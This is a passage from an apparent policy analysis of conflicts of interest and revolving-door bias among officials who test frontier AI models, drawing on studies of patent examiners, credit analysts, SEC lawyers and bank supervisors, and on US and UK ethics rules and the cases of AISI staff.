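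De Chiara and Schwarz's model assumes that officials can't invent evidence against the company, which is doubtful for AI. A determined tester can find some weakness in almost any AI system, so nearly every official would qualify for the exemption, and some would exaggerate to make sure they did. They also warn that a company might invest too little in making its product safe, because it could then hire officials more often.

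Whether leniency or rigour does more for an official's prospects in industry probably depends on the job. Eckstein and colleagues argue that the effects of the revolving door vary with the agency an official leaves, her seniority and her destination. An engineer who wants to join a lab's security team has good reason to show skill. The head of an oversight body who hopes to run a lab's government relations may get more credit for having been easy to work with. She also has more influence than the engineer over what the body publishes.

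### Loyalty to a past employer and a shared outlook

A tester who does not want a job at a lab may still be biased because she used to work there, and a ban on future jobs does not address this. She may trust her former colleagues' explanations too readily or feel disloyal when she criticises them. She may also be biased against the lab, since some people leave a company because they think it is reckless. Bias from a past job concerns one company and is likely to be strongest when she has just arrived in government, whereas the hope of a future job grows more important as she prepares to leave.

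Officials can also come to share the industry's views without having made a bargain with it or worked in it. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls this *cultural capture*. Older theories of capture assumed that officials followed their material interests. Kwak argues that officials are also more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people they know socially and people of high status.

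He quotes the economist Willem Buiter, who described officials absorbing an industry's objectives and view of reality "as if by osmosis". Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority, similarly described regulators who engaged in "problem solving with" a bank instead of enforcing the rules. AISI also solves problems with companies when it reports a weakness and helps to fix it. This makes models safer, but it could also lead testers to see a launch as a project they share with the company.

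Cultural capture is hard to prove because the officials sincerely believe they are serving the public, and they may be right. Kwak gives the example of Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over credit card late fees. While the case was in court, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which freed the bank from California's limits. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Smiley lost. This looks like a favour to the bank, but Kwak admits that freeing banks from fifty sets of state rules could plausibly have made credit cheaper.

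Some people at frontier AI labs think their own products could cause a catastrophe. An official who shared their views might be very strict about biological weapons but pay little attention to, say, how employers use AI in hiring.

### What AI policy experts say about industry influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked experts how companies influence AI policy, mainly in the United States. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, and the rest were with people from universities, research organisations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

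| Form of influence | Interviews naming it as important |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by deciding which risks people discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials see | 9 |
| Officials' respect for industry's expertise or social status | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

The revolving door wasn't among the experts' most common answers, and they disagreed about it. Some said it was not yet a major issue, while others expected it to become one when governments began to regulate general-purpose AI. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because few credible experts were both independent of the industry and unlikely to seek work in it after leaving government.

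Seven interviews mentioned status, one of Kwak's channels, but nobody suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry as Kwak thinks they did with finance. Most interviewees didn't believe that companies had captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues use a demanding definition of capture, which requires both industry influence and a result that harms the public interest.

These counts measure how many experts thought a form of influence important, not how much it changes decisions. The interviews are also nearly three years old and mostly concern lawmaking. None of the interviewees worked for a testing body, where an official's hopes for her next job could affect a particular test result. The remedies Wei and colleagues suggest include better pay for officials and training in AI for government ethics offices, whose reviewers often don't know what different jobs at an AI company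 involve.

News coverage gives a similar picture. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for 27 forms of industry influence in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. Only ten involved the revolving door, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. Six of the ten came from a set of 25 articles that researchers had chosen because they concerned capture. The revolving door appeared in about 5 per cent of a more systematic sample of 75 Reuters articles. Journalists are also more likely to report a minister's new job than an engineer's, so we can't use the study to estimate how often testers move or whether moving affects their work.

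Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared that industry influence would make AI rules too weak. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, worries instead that powerful organisations could use safety regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviews touched on companies using AI policy against their competitors, and one expert thought this irrelevant when a single training run costs billions of dollars. But if Metcalf is right, leniency is only one way to please a future employer. An official who wanted a job at a large lab could appear strict by insisting on safety tests that its smaller competitors couldn't afford.

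## What studies of other regulators found about the revolving door

AI testing bodies are too new and too small for anyone to have measured whether their staff are lenient toward future employers. The evidence comes from older agencies, whose officials have made thousands of decisions and have had decades to change jobs. Some studies compare officials who later joined industry with colleagues who stayed, while others compare how the same official treated different companies.

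Most of these studies are hard to interpret because researchers usually learn that an official was interested in a job only when she takes it. A food inspector who gave a restaurant top marks and later went to work there may have been trying to get the job. She may also have just liked the restaurant, or her good marks may have attracted an offer she never sought. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, point out that leniency before a move is consistent with these innocent explanations as well as with an attempt to win the job.

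### Patent examiners

The most detailed evidence of bias comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Most inventors apply through a law firm, and these firms like to recruit former examiners, so an examiner may be judging an application from her next employer. After two years at the office, an examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000, while a patent attorney can start on as much as $160,000.

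Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched about a million patent decisions from 2001 to 2015 to individual examiners, and the examiners to the firms that later hired them. Patents suit this kind of study because one examiner makes each decision. Supervisors must approve it, but they are busy and mostly sign what they receive. The patent office also assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist group, so examiners can't pick the easy ones from firms they like.

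Patent examiners granted between 12.6 and 17.6 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them. A firm that would normally succeed with about 67 of every 100 applications succeeded with about 76 to 79 when a future employee was judging them. The lower figure comes from a stricter comparison, which accounts for some examiners being more generous to everyone and some firms filing better applications. The margin of error for that figure puts the increase in the grant rate between about 3 and 14 percentage points, so the size of the bias is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

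Tabakovic and Wollmann tested in several ways whether examiners approve a firm's applications and later work there simply because they think well of it. They found that examiners were also about 5 percentage points more likely to approve applications from other firms in the same postcode as the one that hired them. This makes sense if an examiner knew where she wanted to live but not which firm would have a vacancy.

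The bias was also larger when the job market was stronger, though an examiner's honest opinion of a law firm shouldn't depend on the economy. It averaged 7.4 percentage points in years when private employers added few jobs and 16 points in years of strong job growth.

The last test used the examiners' universities, because people tend to take jobs near where they studied. Examiners who later left the office were more generous to firms near their old university, while those who stayed showed no such pattern. The examiners had chosen their universities before they judged any patents, so their decisions can't have caused their preference for working in that area.

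The favoured patents were also worse. Later patents cited them 21 to 27 per cent less often, and citations are a common, if rough, measure of an invention's importance. The favoured patents were broader too. Examination usually narrows a patent's shortest main claim by adding about 65 words of qualification, but examiners added about 12 to 14 fewer words for their future employers.

These findings are strong evidence that the hope of a job changed examiners' decisions, but they don't establish that examiners made deals with firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that an unspoken understanding or a social norm would produce the same results. The bias also affected few patents, because only 7 per cent of applications went to examiners who later joined a law firm or a similar practice, and only a fraction of those came from the firm that would hire the examiner.

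### Credit analysts

Analysts at credit-rating agencies often leave to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies, to separate favouritism from real improvements in a company's finances. It found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but found no evidence that they inflated other companies' ratings. The effect was modest. Tabakovic and Wollmann put it at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in the ratings.

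The main reason for caution in applying these findings to government is that the analysts worked for private firms. A rating agency may lose investors' trust if its ratings are inaccurate, which should restrain its analysts somewhat. A government office doesn't have investors to lose, so the bias could be larger there. It could also be smaller, because the companies being rated paid the agencies, whose managers may have tolerated generous ratings.

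The economist Elisabeth Kempf studied analysts at Moody's who rated complex securities and later joined investment banks. *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) notes that the prospect of such a job could in theory make ratings more or less accurate. Kempf found that the analysts who left were more accurate than their colleagues overall. According to ProMarket, an economics publication at the University of Chicago, they did no worse on average when they rated their future employers' securities, but their ratings of those securities got worse in their last year at Moody's.

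Patent examiners who left show a similar pattern. The patents they granted generally received about 6 to 9 per cent more citations than their colleagues' patents, and only those they granted to future or prospective employers were worse. So the people industry hires may be better than average at their jobs and still be biased towards one company. An agency that checked only a leaver's overall record would probably miss the bias.

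McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes a study of SEC staff who review companies' filings. Reviewers favoured their former employers, but less as time passed. The research suggests that rules lasting one or two years may be too short and too narrow to deal with this bias.

### Government lawyers

SEC lawyers who sue companies are in a different position from patent examiners, because the firms that might hire them sell the ability to win cases. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (2014), deHaan, Koh and colleagues compared the theory that officials show off their skill with the theory that they go easy on future employers, using data on the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on civil lawsuits between 1990 and 2007. Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great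 Problem* (2012) reports that lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had been more aggressive than the others, and were more likely to refer cases to the Justice Department or name a chief executive as a defendant.

This supports Che's argument that officials regulate aggressively to show what they know. But the study covers only cases that became lawsuits, so a strong case that a lawyer quietly dropped would not appear in the data. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his organisation had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before an investigation reached the point of a lawsuit.

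The study also compares lawyers with one another rather than comparing how each lawyer treated different opponents. A lawyer could be tough in general but lenient toward the one firm she hoped to join, as the patent examiners were. In a published discussion of the study, Hayes (2015) questions how it measures strictness and the lawyers' incentives. Incentives are especially hard to measure, because a lawyer who joined a defence firm in 2006 may not have been thinking about one when she brought a case in 2001. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on the SEC's enforcement staff inconclusive.

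A newer study of government lawyers suggests the opposite. Miller and Curry (2026) linked the careers of federal prosecutors to the outcomes of their cases against companies. Prosecutors who later left for private practice were more lenient to corporate defendants than those who stayed in government, most clearly when a big law firm was involved. Prosecutors of white-collar crime might hope to work at such firms, so this looks like the bias found among patent examiners. But prosecutors who already had some sympathy for companies might be more likely to leave to defend them, and comparing leavers with stayers can't rule that out.

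### Bank supervisors

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tested the theories using the career histories of more than 35,000 current and former American bank regulators, which they collected from CVs posted online. They compared movements in and out of regulation with how often regulators took enforcement action in each state, but did not look at any individual's decisions.

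Lucca and colleagues found that more people both joined and left bank regulation when enforcement was intense. If supervisors exchanged leniency for jobs, one would expect more of them to leave for banks when enforcement was light. Lucca and colleagues prefer a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which strict and complicated supervision teaches officials things that banks will pay for.

The finding counts against a crude version of the bribery theory but not against bias in particular cases. When regulators crack down, every bank needs people who understand the rules, and it may hire lenient supervisors as eagerly as strict ones. State totals can't show whether the lenient or the strict supervisors got the jobs. The sample also leaves out anyone who didn't post a CV.

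The economist John Cochrane (2014) noted that about 10 per cent of people in the same sample moved between regulation and industry each year, and that the flow had doubled since the financial crisis. Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88 per cent of those who started in regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64 per cent of those who started in 2008; the best-educated regulators left soonest.

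### What companies do after hiring a regulator

Researchers can also study whether companies change how much risk they take after hiring a former regulator. A company that hired her to help it avoid penalties should start taking more risks, while one that wanted her expertise might take fewer.

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied executives at American financial firms from 2001 to 2015. The number of top executives per firm with regulatory experience rose by 24 per cent. On the day a firm announced such a hire, its shares rose by an average of 0.6 per cent more than its industry's. For a bank worth $10 billion, that difference would be $60 million, which is likely far more than any executive's salary.

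Investors would welcome both expertise and influence, so share prices don't show which one a hire brings. The firms' behaviour is better evidence. In the quarter after a hire, measures of firms' risk fell and measures of their risk management rose. The change was largest when the new executive came from a regulator that directly monitors firms' risk-taking, and it did not appear when unregulated firms made similar hires.

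This is decent evidence that companies hire regulators for their skill. But a bank that has already decided to become safer, perhaps because its supervisor insisted, might hire a former supervisor as part of the plan. Her hiring would then seem to have caused a change that would have happened anyway.

Other companies seem to gain government business by hiring former officials. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio (2025) examined 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 firms. More than half of the firms had at least one former official of an American executive agency. Firms became more likely to win government contracts after they appointed a regulator who had left office within the previous two years. They think the recent official's knowledge explains this. *How Firms, Bureaucrats, and Ministries Benefit from the Revolving Door* (2026) used records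 of the first job of every former civil servant in Japan. High-ranking officials from the elite economic ministries were more likely to join profit-making firms, and the firms gained from hiring them.

None of these results measures how the official behaved in office. A bank may become safer after hiring a former supervisor even if that supervisor had been too lenient with it for years.

### What happens when the law restricts moves

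Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied officials who were still in government. American federal employees whose basic pay reaches a set level ($172,400 in 2021) are restricted from contacting their old agency for a year after they leave, while those paid even slightly less are not. If officials didn't care about industry jobs, there would be no reason for salaries to cluster just above or below that level.

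In 33 agencies, many of them financial regulators, salaries clustered just below the threshold that triggers the post-employment restriction. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 49 per cent of staff in these agencies responded to the restriction, giving up an average of $6,400 a year to avoid it by accepting fewer promotions and slower pay rises as they approached the threshold. Until then, these employees had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues. They were also more likely to leave government, and those who left were more likely to become lobbyists.

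SEC staff were exempt from the restriction until 2013, and their salaries bunched below the threshold only after the exemption ended. The restriction therefore probably caused the bunching.

The end of the exemption also made industry jobs less attractive to SEC attorneys who earned more than the threshold, but did not affect those who earned less. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that the higher-paid attorneys then increased their enforcement activity, which suggests that the hope of an industry job had been making them more lenient. This is better evidence than a comparison of attorneys who left with those who stayed, because a change in the law altered the attorneys' job prospects, so the researchers did not have to infer those prospects from later careers.

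That finding is also hard to reconcile with deHaan and colleagues' finding that SEC lawyers who later joined defence firms were stricter. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang likewise found that senior American regulators who move between government and industry issue more regulation and enforce it more strictly than their peers. Kalmenovitz co-wrote both this study and the one it conflicts with, so a difference between rival schools of thought can't explain the conflict.

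Both results could be true. Companies may prefer to hire strict, ambitious people, and each of those people may still be somewhat less strict than she would have been with no prospect of an industry job. Suppose an ambitious attorney would bring ten cases a year if she could never leave for industry, but brings eight because she can, while her less ambitious colleague brings six. She is stricter than her colleague, but the revolving door still results in two fewer cases a year. The studies also measure different things. The one by deHaan and colleagues looked at how hard lawyers fought once a case was in court, but an attorney who wants to please industry can do so less visibly by opening fewer cases.

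The rest of the evidence in *Closing the Revolving Door* is weaker. Agencies where salaries bunched issued 8.9 fewer rules than the others, and their rules required less paperwork. Kalmenovitz and colleagues see this as leniency. But a financial regulator differs from the Department of Veterans Affairs in many ways besides its staff's job prospects, and agencies that issue fewer rules might be writing better ones.

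The estimates also changed considerably between drafts. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023) summarises a version that Kalmenovitz presented in April 2023, six months before the later draft.

| | April 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies where salaries bunched | 13 | 33 |
| Share of their staff who responded | 32% | 49% |
| Pay they gave up, as a share of the average salary | 5% | 7.4% |
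| Effect of doubling the restriction on leniency | Down 2% | Down 0.5% |
| Effect of doubling it on the supply of staff | Down 0.14% | Down 0.13% |
| Effect of abolishing it on leniency | Up almost 3% | Up 1.7% |
| Effect of abolishing it on the supply of staff | Up 0.07% | Up 0.2% |

The *Journal of Finance* later accepted the paper, according to Xiao. The bunching is clear in both versions, but the predictions in the lower half of the table deserve less confidence because they come from a simulation. The predicted effects are small in both versions, partly because a longer restriction gives officials more reason to stay under the threshold, where it doesn't apply. The restriction is also fairly mild, since a former official can still advise her new employer behind the scenes. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of what a ban on working for a regulated company would do.

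Congressional staff respond in the same way. A 2007 law barred those who earned at least 75 per cent of a member's salary from lobbying their former employers for a year. Elisa Wirsching studied every full-time staffer from 2001 to 2016 and found that salaries bunched just below the cutoff after the law. The bunching was strongest among staff whose connections were most valuable to lobbyists, so the ban missed many of the people it most needed to cover. PoliSciData's *Postemployment Ban Prompts Staff To Sort Into Lower-Paid Jobs* adds that those who stayed below the cutoff became lobbyists more often and earned more when they started lobbying.

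But a ban that officials can't avoid might deter good people from taking the job. *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) compared the commissioners who regulate electricity and other utilities in American states with and without such laws. Where a law existed, commissioners were less likely to work in the private sector afterwards, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms.

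States that pass these laws may differ from those that don't, so the laws may not have caused the lack of expertise. A state might have passed one because its commissioners were already weak, or after a scandal that also put off good candidates. Kalmenovitz and colleagues describe the effects in Law and Long's later study of commissioners as limited.

*Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026), a study of state legislators, deals with this problem better. States adopted their laws at different times, so the study compares each state before and after the change with states that had not yet acted. Once a law was in force, fewer new candidates ran for office and sitting legislators became more likely to seek re-election. A restriction can therefore keep people in a public job as well as discourage them from starting one. The Cato Institute counts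 39 states with such laws by March 2025.

Politics is very different from AI testing, and people run for office for reasons that have little to do with pay. But a legislator's later earnings depend mostly on connections, while a tester could earn a high salary in industry without entering government. If a restriction discourages legislators, who have relatively little to lose by it, it would probably discourage testers more.

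### Why the findings differ, and where AI testers fit

*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) uses the careers of 6,430 directors and officers of large American companies to argue that the revolving door's effects depend on the agency and the role. The studies above support this view and suggest which features of a job matter. None of them covers AI, so everything below about AI testers is inferred by comparing their jobs with the ones studied.

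The most important factor may be whether officials make decisions about firms that might hire them. The patent examiners judged applications from possible employers, the credit analysts rated possible employers, and both groups were biased. The SEC's lawyers sued companies but hoped to work for the law firms that defend such companies, and a defence firm has little reason to resent a lawyer who beat another firm's client. AI testers are closer to the examiners, because the labs they test might also hire them.

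The number of potential employers also matters. Patent examiners showed the bias even though an examiner who annoys one law firm can apply to dozens of others. An AI tester has far fewer options, although rivalry between the labs offsets this a little.

Individual AI testers seem to have less room to be lenient than patent examiners. An examiner can grant a patent almost alone, while a team usually tests a frontier model, and a colleague can rerun the same prompts. A tester might still be lenient in decisions that nobody repeats, such as when to stop looking for problems or which of two risks to investigate first. The SEC evidence suggests that these choices deserve the most attention, since lawyers there fought hard in court but may have opened fewer cases.

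An SEC lawsuit is public, so a lawyer who handles it well shows her skill to every firm in the industry. Most patent decisions are public too, but hardly anyone reads them. An AI tester's work is visible mainly to the lab she is testing, which sees how she broke its model. If the oversight body publishes little, as CAISSI did for much of 2026, outsiders have no way to notice when she is lenient. Publishing more would reward rigour, because other labs could see it, and would make leniency riskier for her.

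Quality is the hardest feature to compare, because some mistakes in AI testing seem easier to detect than others. Investors can eventually check a credit rating against how the bond performs, which may be why the bias there was small. Nobody can tell on the day a patent is granted whether it is a good one. If an AI tester wrongly says a model's safeguards are strong, hobbyists may well break them within days of the model's release, and the mistake will be public. A mistake about whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon could stay hidden much longer.

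AI testers therefore resemble patent examiners, the most worrying comparison, in who might hire them, but their discretion is less of a concern. An oversight body could learn more from its own records. When a tester leaves for a lab, a second team could repeat some of her tests of that lab's models from her last year and some of her tests of other labs' models. A few such cases would prove nothing statistically, but Kempf's results suggest that the last year is the right period to check.

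## Officials who arrive from AI companies: shares, former employers and recusal

An oversight body always knows which of its testers came from an AI lab, so it can deal with their conflicts of interest before they start work. It can rarely do this for testers who hope to join a lab, because it seldom knows who they are. A former employee's tie to a lab may be shares, a spouse who still works there, or only friendships and habits of thought, and a remedy for one of these may do nothing about the others.

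### Actual, potential and apparent conflicts

A tester at AISI who still owns shares in OpenAI has an actual conflict of interest while she tests an OpenAI model, and a potential one if her manager might assign her that work next month. If she has sold the shares but outsiders reasonably think she still has a stake, the conflict is only apparent, or "perceived" in many British documents. An apparent conflict is the easiest to fix, because publishing proof of the sale may be enough.

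A private company usually restricts the sale of its shares, so a tester who joins an oversight body from a private AI company may have to wait to sell hers until the company lists on a stock exchange or offers to buy them back. Until then she has an actual conflict whenever she tests the company's models, and the company may control when she gets her money. She could give up the shares or sign away any future profit from them.

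Former Anthropic staff used to have difficulty selling their shares. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company, so they should be able to sell once any initial restrictions end. But the listing increases the conflict of interest for anyone who keeps their shares, because a government report on a new Anthropic model could move the share price the same day.

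A tester may also have to assess a rival of her former employer. If she left OpenAI with no shares and now tests a Google DeepMind model, she gains nothing from a harsh report, so she has at most an apparent conflict of interest. But if she kept OpenAI shares, a report that delays Google's launch could make her richer. In a market with a handful of competitors, owning shares in one lab creates some conflict of interest when assessing any of the others.

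A tester whose spouse works at a lab can have an actual conflict even if she has never worked in the industry. If the spouse owns shares in the lab, the household gains when the lab does well. The financial conflict is weaker if the spouse has only a fixed salary, but the tester would still find it awkward to write that her spouse's team had built a dangerous product.

A strong prior view on AI risk isn't a conflict of interest, because a belief is not a private interest. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times that called for slowing the race to "God-like AI", and two months later he was chairing the body that became AISI. Unlike shares, his opinion was not something he could be asked to sell. Disqualifying people for their views would also exclude almost everyone who had thought hard about the subject, including those who think the risks are exaggerated.

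American courts make it hard to disqualify an official from making a rule because of her opinions. Since a 1979 case about the Federal Trade Commission, challengers have had to show that the official has an "unalterably closed mind". If most of a body's staff share a strong view, the remedy is to hire people who disagree with them and let outsiders check the body's methods.

Worry about AI risk has become a weaker sign of loyalty to Anthropic, though critics sometimes treat it as one because the company's founders shared that worry. Nolan reports a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it, so a tester from that movement might well be hostile to the company.

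### Where the usual remedies fail

Governments deal with conflicts of interest through disclosure, divestiture, recusal and waivers. All four work better in a field with hundreds of companies than in one with five.

Disclosure means that an official declares her interests to her employer or the public. It lets others watch for bias, but it doesn't remove the bias or show readers how much to discount a report. It is also less informative where ties to AI companies are common. If nine of the ten people who can run a test have worked at a lab, learning that a report's author is one of them hardly helps.

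Divestiture completely removes an official's financial interest in a company, provided she can find a buyer, but it doesn't affect her friendships there or her view of the company. If she can choose when to sell, she could wait until good news she already knows about becomes public.

Recusal disrupts little work when an official has many other cases. Suppose an oversight body divides its time equally among five labs. A tester who withdraws from work on her former employer loses a fifth of her job. If she must also avoid any report that compares that lab with its competitors, she may have little left to do. If six of the body's twelve testers came from the same lab, only the other six, who know its models least, can test them.

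Recusal is even harder for the head of an oversight body, because her staff know her views and depend on her for promotion. If she recuses herself from a decision about her old company, the deputy who makes it will still report to her afterwards.

A *waiver* is official permission to work on a matter despite a conflict of interest. It can be sensible when the interest is small and the official has rare expertise. But almost every expert in AI testing has rare expertise, so the same argument could justify most waivers. The person who grants the waiver often wanted to hire the official, and so has a reason to think the conflict is minor.

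### The American rules

The main American rule is a criminal law, section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code. An official breaks it if she takes part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. Taking part includes giving advice, making recommendations and investigating, according to NIH's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*. A tester therefore can't avoid the law by leaving the final decision to her manager. A wilful breach carries up to five years in prison.

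Applying section 208 to a tester takes four steps:

1. **Find the interests that count.** The Office of Government Ethics' guide, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, lists the official's own interests and those of her spouse, minor children and business partners. The interests of an organisation that employs her, or with which she is negotiating for a job, also count.
2. **Decide whether the work is a particular matter.** A test of one company's model is. A safety rule for frontier labs probably is too, because they are a small and identifiable group. A broad policy on AI in the whole economy is not.
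3. **Look for a "direct and predictable effect" on the interest.** The Office of Government Ethics, in *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016), uses this phrase for the required link. Blocking the release of OpenAI's next model would predictably affect OpenAI's shareholders. The effect of a critical report about Google on those shareholders is more speculative, so the law may not cover it.
4. **Check for an exemption or a waiver.** If there is neither, the official must recuse herself or get rid of the interest.

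The federal regulation *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* exempts certain mutual funds and securities, among other things. Its exemption for small shareholdings applies to publicly traded companies, so a tester may be able to keep a few Anthropic shares now but could not have relied on the exemption when Anthropic was private.

To get an individual waiver under section 208(b)(1), an official must fully disclose the interest to the person responsible for her appointment. Before she does the work, that person must decide in writing that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of her service. Federal guidance allows the person to consider the holding's size relative to her total assets. A billionaire could therefore get a waiver for a $1 million stake that would disqualify an engineer with few other assets. Considering relative size makes some sense as a way to measure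 temptation, but it also makes the rule most lenient for the people with the largest investments.

Members of advisory committees face an easier test for a waiver. Section 208(b)(3), as reproduced on Justia, allows one if the need for a member's services outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest, even when the member's financial interest is substantial.

A separate regulation covers ties that aren't financial. The Code of Federal Regulations (2002) lists "covered relationships", which include any employer an official has worked for within the last year and the employer of her spouse, parent or dependent child. If one of these is a party to a matter, the official should stay out of it when a "reasonable person with knowledge of the relevant facts would question" her impartiality (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). Her agency can still let her take part if it decides that the government's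 need for her outweighs the doubt about her impartiality.

The list covers the employer of a husband or wife but not that of an unmarried partner, a gap that matters in a young industry. A tester whose boyfriend works at a frontier lab would be covered only by a general provision, under which officials should raise any other circumstances that might call their impartiality into question.

A stricter rule applies if the former employer gave the official a special payment when she left for government. *Extraordinary payments from former employers* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021) bars her for two years from particular matters in which that employer is a party. The threshold is $10,000, counting investments as well as cash (Code of Federal Regulations, 2005). Ordinary severance pay under an existing company scheme doesn't count. A lab that let all departing employees keep their unvested shares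 would therefore not trigger the rule, but a lab that did so only for an engineer joining CAISI probably would.

| | Section 208 | One-year impartiality rule | Two-year payment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A financial interest | A recent employer, or a close relative's employer | A special payment above $10,000 |
| Test of that company's model | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Rule for all frontier labs | Usually covered | Not automatically covered | Not covered |
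| How long it lasts | As long as the interest does | One year after leaving the employer | Two years from the payment |
| Possible consequence of a breach | Criminal prosecution | Discipline | Discipline |

Suppose an engineer leaves a lab on 1 January 2027 with shares and a special payment of $200,000, joins CAISSI on 1 April and sells the shares on 1 October. Until she sells the shares, she probably can't help write a rule for frontier labs. After that she can, but she can't test the lab's models until January 2029. Without the special payment, she could test them from January 2028, nine months after joining CAISSI.

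For AI, the weakest part of this system is that it lets officials work on general rules. In an example from the 2005 regulations, an official who received such a payment from a coal mine operator may not decide whether that operator has to restore a particular site, but she may help draft a law on restoring all coal mines. One operator gains little from a law that covers hundreds, but a rule for frontier labs covers so few companies that a former employee could shape it around her old employer's practices without naming the company.

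A year is also fairly short, given how gradually SEC reviewers' bias towards their former employers faded. But under a longer ban, the best-informed testers would spend much of their time in government barred from working on the models they understand.

### The British rules and Ian Hogarth

Britain's Civil Service Management Code is broader than the American rules and, unlike them, sets no standard recusal period for former employers. It requires civil servants to declare to their department any business interests or shareholdings that they could further through their official position, including those of a spouse, partner or child. They must follow the department's instructions on keeping, selling or managing those interests. A breach is normally a disciplinary matter.

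This gives a department more freedom to fit the remedy to the person. It could keep a tester away from her old lab for three years, or for three months if she had been a junior employee there. But a permanent secretary, the civil servant who runs a department, may be under pressure to get a scarce expert started quickly. Outsiders also struggle to judge the result, because the declaration goes to the department, not the public.

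Hogarth's case is an exception, because the terms are public. As AISI's chair, he came under a code for board members of public bodies. The UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) sets out what he agreed with the science department's permanent secretary in June 2023. The agreement covered any "actual, potential or perceived" conflict and had three main requirements:

- He would not hold investments directly related to AISI's work.
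- He would recuse himself from procurement decisions about companies in which he had a financial interest.
- He would not share non-public information from the job with outside interests.

Four of his investments fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three. He kept shares in Stability AI, but arranged to receive no personal gain from them. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although the agreement didn't require it.

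Under the most useful term, Hogarth sold his shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, even if they were worth more on the day of the sale. He therefore had no financial reason to delay the sale or to help Anthropic in the meantime. But if the shares had risen, the buyers would get them at a discount, and the declaration doesn't identify the buyers.

The agreement was weaker on Hogarth's continuing role as a general partner at Plural, an investment firm. He recused himself from Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within AISI's scope, and from any direct economic interest in them, except where he was only a minority passive investor in a collective fund. He and his wife could also keep other holdings, because these were in companies outside AISI's scope. That scope is wide and changes with the technology, so a company that seemed irrelevant in 2023 might have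 been relevant by 2025.

Despite these gaps, the agreement handled an unusually large conflict well. It fixed the price, used a separate arrangement for shares he kept, and made the terms public. Neither the agreement nor any sale of shares could show whether an early investor in Anthropic still thought better of the company than of its rivals.

### Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, worked at OpenAI and then at Google DeepMind. According to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025), Jade Leung left her job as governance lead at OpenAI in 2023 to become AISI's chief technology officer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are two of the companies whose models matter most to AISI.

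If AISI had barred both from all work on their former employers, it would have lost much of the benefit of hiring them. Under the American one-year rule, Leung could have worked on OpenAI's models from some time in 2024. Any shares they held, and what the department told them to do with those shares, would matter more than their job history. As civil servants they would have had to declare relevant holdings, but the department doesn't have to publish terms like Hogarth's for every member of staff.

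Leung also became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025, replacing Matt Clifford. She divided her time between Downing Street and AISI and reported to both the prime minister and the science secretary. The department's job description, which Markson quotes, includes positioning Britain to "unlock the benefits" of AI and mentions economic growth.

Leung's conflict is between two public duties. It is not a conflict of interest in the usual sense, because she gains nothing privately from holding both jobs. An adviser who wants a lab to open an office in London may find it inconvenient if her colleagues at AISI have just broken the lab's new model. Selling shares would not help, and recusal would hardly work because both jobs concern the same companies.

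The arrangement also has a clear advantage, because a warning from AISI can reach the prime minister through someone who understands it. Transformer cites Leung's position as one reason AISI has more influence in government than its American counterpart. AISI could keep that advantage and reduce the risk by leaving the wording of test reports to people who don't also advise Downing Street.

### Collin Burns and the US centre

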